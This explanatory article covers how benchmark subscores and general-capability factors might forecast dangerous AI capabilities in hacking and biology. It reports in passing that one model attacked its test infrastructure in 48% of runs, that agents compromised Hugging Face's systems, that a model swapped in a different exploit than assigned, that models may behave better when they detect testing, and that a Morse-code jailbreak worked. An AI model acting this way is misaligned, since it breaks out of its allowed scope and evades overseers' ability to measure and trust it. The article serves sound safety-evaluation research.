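# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities and behaviours from benchmark subscores

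## What is being predicted, and from what

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it can break into computer systems, help someone make a pathogen, manipulate people, or copy itself and keep running without permission. Good tests of these dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, but a new model usually arrives with dozens of scores from cheaper, ordinary tests of coding, mathematics, science and reasoning. Forecasting dangerous capabilities from benchmark subscores means using those scores to estimate how the model would do on the expensive tests, or how it will behave once people use it.

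In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had to decide how dangerous its new model's hacking ability was. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, and measured how far each could turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Their scores on two other tests were much closer, and anyone who saw only those would expect the models to be about equally good at hacking. Astra scored 74.1% and Sol 72.7% on DeepSWE, a coding test, and they scored 96.0% and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

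Other scores did rise. Astra gained about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, compared with Sol's 17.8%. A forecaster has to choose which score to use before the outcome is known, which is harder than identifying the right one afterwards.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

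A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A subscore is a model's score on one benchmark, or on the benchmarks in one domain, such as coding. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as exploit software or acquire computing resources. The categories overlap because developers often use public benchmarks in their dangerous-capability evaluations.

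Capability is what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the philosophers' definition, in which being able to do X means that a system would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Nobody observes capability directly, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as a latent property that evaluators infer from successes and failures on tasks of varying difficulty. Propensity is how often a model does something when it is able to and has the opportunity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines it more loosely as what the model tends to do.

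A single score can reflect both capability and behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's true capability lies somewhere between those figures, so the raw score alone doesn't show whether it is above or below the threshold.

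Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says a capability claim that omits elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Two tests of Astra show how much elicitation matters. OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a hardened browser. After 29 hours it broke into a build that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests in sealed environments without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Both results can be right, since the set-ups differed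 and the targets probably did too. OpenAI also describes its own results as a lower bound.

A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

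### Four targets

Even predicting a score on one test from a score on another, the closest thing to predict, can go wrong. On ExploitBench, which contains 41 older V8 flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Sol did about four-fifths as well as Astra on that test, but only about one-seventh as well on the newer flaws. OpenAI suspects that both models' training data included some of the older flaws. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

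The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation is further away, and it is often a verdict. OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only the goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company based this verdict on both benchmarks and expert-led attacks on real software. OpenAI had already made a rough forecast from preliminary results, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, and the fuller testing confirmed this.

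What a model does in use depends on its propensities, its users and its safeguards as well as its capabilities. OpenAI used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, Sol attacked the infrastructure in 48% of runs (an earlier OpenAI post gives 56%), while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found that, across many models, general capability, as measured by the ratings users give chatbots in blind comparisons, was largely unrelated to the propensity to choose harmful tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked high on both, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a high capability rating but a much lower propensity than most of the models rated above it. However, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better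 than it would elsewhere.

Real-world harm is the target furthest removed from benchmark scores, because it also depends on who has the model, how well the victims defend themselves, and luck. Before Astra's release, AI agents working through ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no malicious user involved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's much-feared Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe. Serious incidents are also rare, so forecasters have very few outcomes to learn from.

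The clearest example of a forecast that holds at one step and fails at the next comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The obvious forecast was that such models would make novices much better at biology, and on computer-based tasks they did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on problems from eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

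Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with almost no lab experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models, which the researchers had chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 77 superforecasters and biology experts beforehand, who predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

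The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the pooled estimate of the gain on a typical task is 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well short of fourfold, although the two studies measured success differently. Some of the reasons for the smaller gain are mundane, and a virology quiz would not have detected them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

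### Models that exist and models that do not

It is easier to forecast how dangerous a model is when it has been built but not fully tested than when it has not been built. Astra's coding and science scores were available before its full cyber evaluation, so a forecaster could work from measured scores and check the forecast as soon as the evaluation was over. For a model due next year, the forecaster must first extrapolate the benchmark scores and then predict from them how dangerous the model will be, and the errors of both steps add up.

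The first of those steps can be badly off on its own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than extending that line would have predicted, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

### Predicting uplift by regression

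A quick way to predict harmful uplift would be useful mainly because measuring it directly is slow. Harmful uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI model than with the tools they already had, and measuring it takes experiments on people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that large studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models change from week to week. For example, participants in an eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues got access to a new model, GPT-5, six weeks in and to another, Claude Opus 4.1, in the final week. The results appeared six months later.

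Vaccaro and colleagues propose to reuse the old experiments. They define uplift as a ratio, U, which is people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it, so that U = 5 means a fivefold improvement. They would then fit a regression, a formula that estimates one quantity from several others, to the models for which somebody has measured U:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are scores on public benchmarks. Each coefficient β is the change in predicted uplift when that benchmark score rises by one point and the others stay the same. If the coefficient on a biology exam were 0.02, a new model that scored ten points higher than the last one on that exam, and the same on everything else, would get a forecast 0.2 higher, such as 2.0 instead of 1.8. Human trials would be for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a danger threshold.

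Benchmark scores mostly rise together, so few models differ on one benchmark while scoring the same on the others. This makes it hard to estimate what a single benchmark contributes to a forecast.

The authors also doubt that one formula would work for every danger. For biological risk, they suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. For cyber risk, they suggest general coding tests and exploit-writing challenges. These combinations are plausible, but the authors don't fit them to data, and hardly any data exist. Their survey lists nine public uplift studies, which yield nine ratios, all for biological tasks. Claude Opus 4 appears twice, with a ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon and 1.82 for reconstructing a virus. A formula that uses only the model's benchmark scores would give the same answer for both, unless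 each task had its own formula. Where novices achieve nothing without AI, U is infinite, which the authors regard as the most alarming result but which an ordinary regression cannot use.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports trial runs with volunteers and concludes that uplift studies should describe how people work with AI and abandon formal hypothesis tests. If other researchers follow that advice, there will be few reliable values of U to predict.

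### Correlation and variance explained

The usual measure of how well one score predicts another is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a plot of the two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line; at −1, they lie exactly on a falling one; at 0, the scores have no straight-line relationship. Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' order instead of their scores, so one extremely high score has less effect. Variance explained, or R², is the share of the variation between models that the forecast accounts for. When the forecast is a straight line fitted to a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared.

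OpenAI's launch tables contain enough data for a small example. Artificial Analysis, a company, combines many tests into the Intelligence Index, and ExploitGym is the exploit-writing benchmark.

| Model | Intelligence Index | GPQA Diamond (science) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | ExploitGym (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 96.0 | 57.9 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 94.6 | 37.3 | 30.3 |
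| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 93.7 | 55.8 | 30.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 93.7 | 52.6 | 22.0 |

Science scores correlate with hacking scores at 0.78 here (R² about 0.60), and the rank correlation is 0.67. The command-line test looks much closer to hacking but correlates with it at only 0.34. These figures don't show that science questions predict hacking better, because the positive correlations come almost entirely from one model, Astra. Without Astra, the science correlation drops to 0.16 and the command-line correlation falls to −0.36.

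Squaring also makes respectable correlations look small. Vaccaro and colleagues at one point ask for an R² above 0.25 before using a harmless stand-in task to predict a dangerous one. With a single predictor, that means a correlation above 0.5. But in their appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and leaves about 94% of the variance unexplained.

The main difficulty is telling whether a model's score in coding, science or reasoning improves a forecast of danger once its overall capability is known. Even a high correlation from hundreds of models would not settle this. A coding score might track hacking because writing an attack takes coding skill. Or it might track hacking only because better models are better at nearly everything, in which case a single measure of overall capability (the general capability factor, in the statistical version) would be enough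 and the coding score would add nothing. Anthropic writes that it did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This seems to support using the single measure, but in the table Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 4.5 points on the composite index and trails it by 12 on ExploitGym.

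## How a general capability factor is extracted from benchmark scores

A forecaster needs a measure of overall capability before testing whether a coding score adds any information beyond it. Researchers derive this measure from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, a single number per model can summarize much of the table.

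The idea of a general capability factor comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, as did children's performance in unrelated school subjects. He proposed that a single underlying trait, g for "general intelligence", explained the pattern, and he developed factor analysis to measure it. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold, and AI models show it more strongly than people do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. The average for people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

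### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate, and then computes the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A standard calculation on these correlations gives the weights, which define the first component. The variance of the weighted sum is the component's eigenvalue. The calculation then finds the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many components as benchmarks.

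After rescaling, each benchmark has a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. Krakauer ran the procedure on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, using the 19 models that had scores on all five. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, which is 90% of the total, and the second was only 0.35. The five weights were nearly identical (0.44 to 0.46), so the first component was almost the same as a plain average of the rescaled scores.

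At the same level of correlation, the first component explains a larger share of the variance when there are fewer benchmarks. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, its share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 75% for two benchmarks but 54% for twelve. Even two unrelated benchmarks give a first component with a 50% share. A 90% share from five benchmarks is therefore less impressive than the same share from fifty.

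Principal component analysis requires few assumptions and always produces a result, but it doesn't separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, including measurement error.

### Common factor analysis

Common factor analysis makes that distinction by assuming something about where scores come from. In the version with one factor, a model's rescaled score on a benchmark is

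score = λ × g + u

Here g is the model's general capability, and λ, the benchmark's loading, is how strongly the benchmark's score depends on g. The term u covers everything particular to that benchmark, including measurement error. The analysis assumes that u is unrelated across benchmarks. The correlation between two benchmarks therefore equals the product of their loadings, and g accounts for λ² of a benchmark's variance.

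For example, across the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's study, scores on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correlated at 0.80 with a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions, and at 0.67 with a US history exam. The composite and the history exam correlated at 0.78. If each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings, the composite's squared loading is 0.80 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.93, so its loading is about 0.97. The same arithmetic gives 0.83 for GSM8K and 0.81 for US history. Ilić and Gignac got 0.96 for the composite using all twelve of their tests and a more elaborate statistical model.

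The example was bound to fit because it had three correlations and three unknown loadings. A fourth test can show that one factor isn't enough. The European history exam correlated at 0.80 with the composite, so its loading should be about 0.83, and it should correlate with US history at 0.83 × 0.81 = 0.67. The actual correlation was 0.97. The two history exams evidently share something besides general capability, perhaps historical knowledge or the reading of long passages. An analyst can account for this by adding another factor, or by allowing the two exams' u terms to correlate, as Ilić and Gignac did.

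A narrow dangerous skill, such as hacking, can appear as a factor only if several tests in the table measure it. If the table contains only one hacking benchmark, any skill specific to hacking ends up in u, mixed with measurement error.

The choice between the two methods hardly affects the general factor. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, computed it both ways and got scores that correlated at 0.99. But Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found that the two methods often produced quite different dimensions beyond the strongest component, and ranked the models differently on them.

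### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. It usually works with individual questions, each answered rightly or wrongly. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, set out the common two-parameter version:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

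The model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is d. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. A simpler version fixes a at 1 for every question. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predicted chances match the recorded answers as well as possible. This gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, on the same scale.

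The method assumes that one ability governs every question and that success follows this S-shaped curve. A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities, whose weights can differ from question to question. Krumdick and colleagues used 65 models and 109,564 questions to test a version with a general ability that affected every question and further abilities that affected some questions more than others. It predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the single-ability version. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

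Item response theory is closely related to factor analysis. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies it to whole-benchmark scores and notes that the result is equivalent to a one-factor model with a separate noise level for each benchmark. In both methods, "ability" is a parameter of an assumed model. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, warns that readers can easily confuse this parameter with measured accuracy.

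### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The formula is

predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, is how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a shallow slope. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

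GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Multiplying the slope by the difference of 4.6 gives 0.966, and exp(−0.966) is 0.381. The predicted score is 1/(1 + 0.381), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's predicted score is 59%. Raising the predicted score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Near the top or bottom of either curve, models of very different capability get almost the same score, so a saturated benchmark adds little to the estimate.

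The formula does not determine the scale, because its predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI refits the index with new data.

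Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. This matters for anyone who puts the ECI into a linear regression, which treats every point as equal. Other indices have less stable units. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Artificial Analysis has changed the basis of its Intelligence Index at least five times without renaming it, and the same models typically kept only 56% to 88% of their old scores.

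**How missing scores are handled.** Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a score for every combination, which is why Krakauer's main analysis used only 19 of 39 models. Averaging whatever scores exist is worse, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks looks more capable than it is. In simulations with a known true ranking, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that the rank correlation between simple averages and the truth fell as low as 0.242 when scores were missing in a biased way. With item response theory, the correlation stayed at 0.993 or above, although real scores may not fit the curve it assumes as well as simulated ones do.

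The ECI fits only the scores that exist. Two benchmarks share a scale because some models were tested on both, or because a chain of other benchmarks connects them. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, as *Frontier Lag* describes. It then includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. These steps don't correct for developers publishing only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

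Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. It still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

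These gaps between predicted and actual scores are called residuals, and they can be large. In an early release of the index, Epoch AI put the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 133.6 and GPT-4.1 mini at 134.7. On a mock mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% and GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber.

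### One factor, three or eight?

Researchers who apply these methods disagree about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and "language modelling", the skill of predicting the next piece of a text. The data covered 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, and 27 tasks. With barely more models than tasks, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, although a Bayesian analysis produced much the same factors. The reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor that influences both.

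In the same year, Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. When he split the tests at random into two separate sets of ten, the general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average. Exam questions on virology loaded on the general factor at 0.95 and those on computer security at 0.96, which left only about 10% and 8% of the variance for anything specific to those subjects. A high virology score in this data was therefore mostly a sign of a generally good model. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had the lowest loading at 0.57, so general capability left 68% of its variance unexplained. However, these were multiple-choice exams taken by the models of 2023, and answering questions about computer security is very different from writing an exploit.

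Many models on such leaderboards are slight variations on one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-copies. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in twelve tests, and they also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The results were similar in larger samples that kept more of the near-copies, so near-copies probably don't explain the general factor.

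Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. They call these factors skills, and they range from everyday language understanding to graduate-level reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) extracted a single factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of variance |
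|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | at least 85% for all eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

Epoch AI used a simpler analysis that avoids the question of how many factors to keep. It computed the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The accompanying notes give the number of benchmarks as 15 and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) If the summary is right, benchmarks in the same category correlate only slightly more strongly than those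 in different categories.

#### Rules for keeping factors

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. This is lenient, because chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. If 60 models had random scores on 44 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue would usually be a little over 3. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance, so it isn't surprising that they kept so many.

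Parallel analysis, a stricter method, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of frontier models, reports a first eigenvalue of 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and no other component passed.

Parallel analysis still leaves room for judgement, and researchers departed from its results in two studies that used scores from Hugging Face. It indicated two factors for Ilić's data, but he kept one because the two correlated at 0.8 and the second mainly reflected TruthfulQA scores. It indicated one factor for Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted badly, so they added the factor for knowledge and reading.

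When there are several factors, the correlations don't determine a unique set of them, so the analyst rotates the axes until the loadings are easy to interpret. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that kept their eight skill factors uncorrelated. Ilić points out that such a rotation makes it mathematically impossible to find a general factor, because it spreads whatever the tests share across the separate skills. The eight skills are therefore poor evidence against a general factor.

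It is also unclear how much the extra detail helps with prediction. For 13 models, Maimon and colleagues compared the average of the eight skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models blind. The rank correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. The skill scores may still help distinguish models with similar averages, which is closer to what someone forecasting danger needs.

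#### Choice of models and benchmarks

The choice of models also affects the result. Epoch AI's data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises correlations. When Krakauer divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. Models may have become more specialised since reasoning models arrived, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

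The choice of benchmarks also affects the factors found. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor rests mostly on tests that score how well a model predicts raw text, and Ilić's set had no such tests. Nineteen of his 22 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, and he dropped those on which many models did no better than guessing. A narrow set like this makes a single factor more likely. More varied tests can be only weakly correlated. In Krakauer's data, a coding test called HumanEval correlated at just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, although that figure may rest on as few as five models.

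### What a dominant factor does and does not show

A dominant factor means that a single ranking accounts for most of the differences among a given group of models on a given set of tests. Forecasters can use that ranking as the baseline that a coding or science score has to beat. The factor's dominance does not indicate how capable the models are, because a group of weak models can produce a strong general factor as easily as a group of strong ones.

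How strongly a test outside the table loads on the factor is also unknown until enough models have taken that test. A new hacking benchmark might load at 0.9 or at 0.4 on a factor extracted from exams. General capability would account for 81% of the variance in hacking scores at 0.9, but only 16% at 0.4.

A dominant factor also doesn't prove that models have a single faculty behind all their skills. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Psychologists have argued since at least 1916 that tests could correlate simply because they draw on overlapping samples of many smaller abilities.

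Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning acquired expertise. They define artificial intelligence in terms of completing novel tasks, but a model trained on most of the internet may have already seen material similar to many test questions. In an earlier paper, Gignac and a colleague argued that the evidence favours achievement. However, developers are not supposed to train models on the benchmarks, so good scores suggest some ability to generalise. The twelve tests could not settle the question because none was a good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Ilić and Gignac left it open and called the factor "artificial general ability".

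How well a forecast works on unfamiliar tasks depends on whether the factor mostly reflects achievement or a general ability to solve problems. If it is mostly achievement, a high score should predict performance on dangerous tasks that resemble the training data, such as exploiting a well-documented type of software flaw, but be less reliable for anything new. If it is general ability, the forecast should be more reliable on new tasks. Either would make benchmark scores rise together, so the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which it is.

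## Why benchmark scores rise together

A forecaster can rely on the general factor only while whatever produces it keeps working the same way. It has at least four possible causes. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task. Larger models may do better at everything. Newer models may do better at everything because data and training methods keep improving. Or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once. More than one of these can be true, and any of them would make scores rise together, but they lead to different predictions about a model trained specifically to hack.

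### Model size

A model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in it, predicts its scores on many tests. Developers choose this number before training, and psychologists who test people have nothing like it. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size.

Kearns used 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, ranging from under one billion parameters to more than 140 billion. Each had scores on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers skills such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the tests was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each test's scores from the logarithm of parameter count, subtracted the predictions, and correlated the residuals. This procedure, called residualising,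 lowered the average correlation to 0.48.

If size were the only reason the scores rose together, controlling for it would have reduced their correlation to about zero. It didn't, because size explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in individual tests. If size explains 31% of the variance in each of two tests that correlate at 0.64, their residuals should correlate at about (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.48. Something other than parameter count also makes some models better than others across the tests.

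Kearns built size into a "structured capabilities model", which has two steps:

capability = w × log(size) + v

score = λ₁ × capability₁ + … + λ₅ × capability₅ + u

In the top line, each of five capabilities rises with model size at a rate w, and v covers everything else that makes one model better than another of the same size. The bottom line is ordinary factor analysis with five factors, and Kearns added the top line. Observational scaling laws, which predict scores from principal components, have no separate term for measurement error. Kearns also converted the scores to allow for random guessing and to straighten the expected S-shaped curve.

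In an ordinary factor analysis of the unconverted scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. In the structured model, which used converted scores and included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was "illusory". But when Kearns left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%, so the change came mainly from converting the scores. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

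Kearns then checked how well each approach predicted scores on a test it had not used. He held out one test at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out test to learn how scores on it related to those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Forecasters face a similar problem, because the next model is usually stronger than the ones they have data for.

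| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average gap came from a single test. The more useful result for a forecaster is that both methods that used other benchmark scores did far better than parameter count alone, which frontier developers rarely publish anyway.

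### Release date

Release date is a proxy for several things that make models better, including the amount of computation used to train them. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training computation above 10²⁴ operations. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the rise is about 17 points. Recent models also outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computation, so better methods account for part of the improvement.

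Two skills can correlate strongly just because both improve each year. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Even if the two tests had nothing else in common, they would correlate at about √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58.

When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from about 0.87, the value implied by the 90% share, to 0.71. Krakauer's own comparison understates this drop because its starting figure, 0.82, comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. A substantial general factor remained after the trend was removed. *One Capability or Many?* made a similar adjustment to a 2026 leaderboard, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that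 drop included zero.

Release date can also distort an analysis when some scores are missing. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a forum post, describes an attempt to group Epoch AI's benchmarks by content. The method grouped them by age instead, because benchmarks released around the same time had scores for the same models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened over time. The first component's share fell from 92% for the 2023–24 models to 80% for models released from April to September 2024, and then to 64% for the latest four. He thinks developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, so models improved at everything together, and that developers then began to specialise, with reasoning models, tools and extra training on code. The 92% and 80% figures rest on only eight and seven models, and no second factor passed his significance test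 in either group, so the specialisation is plausible but not established.

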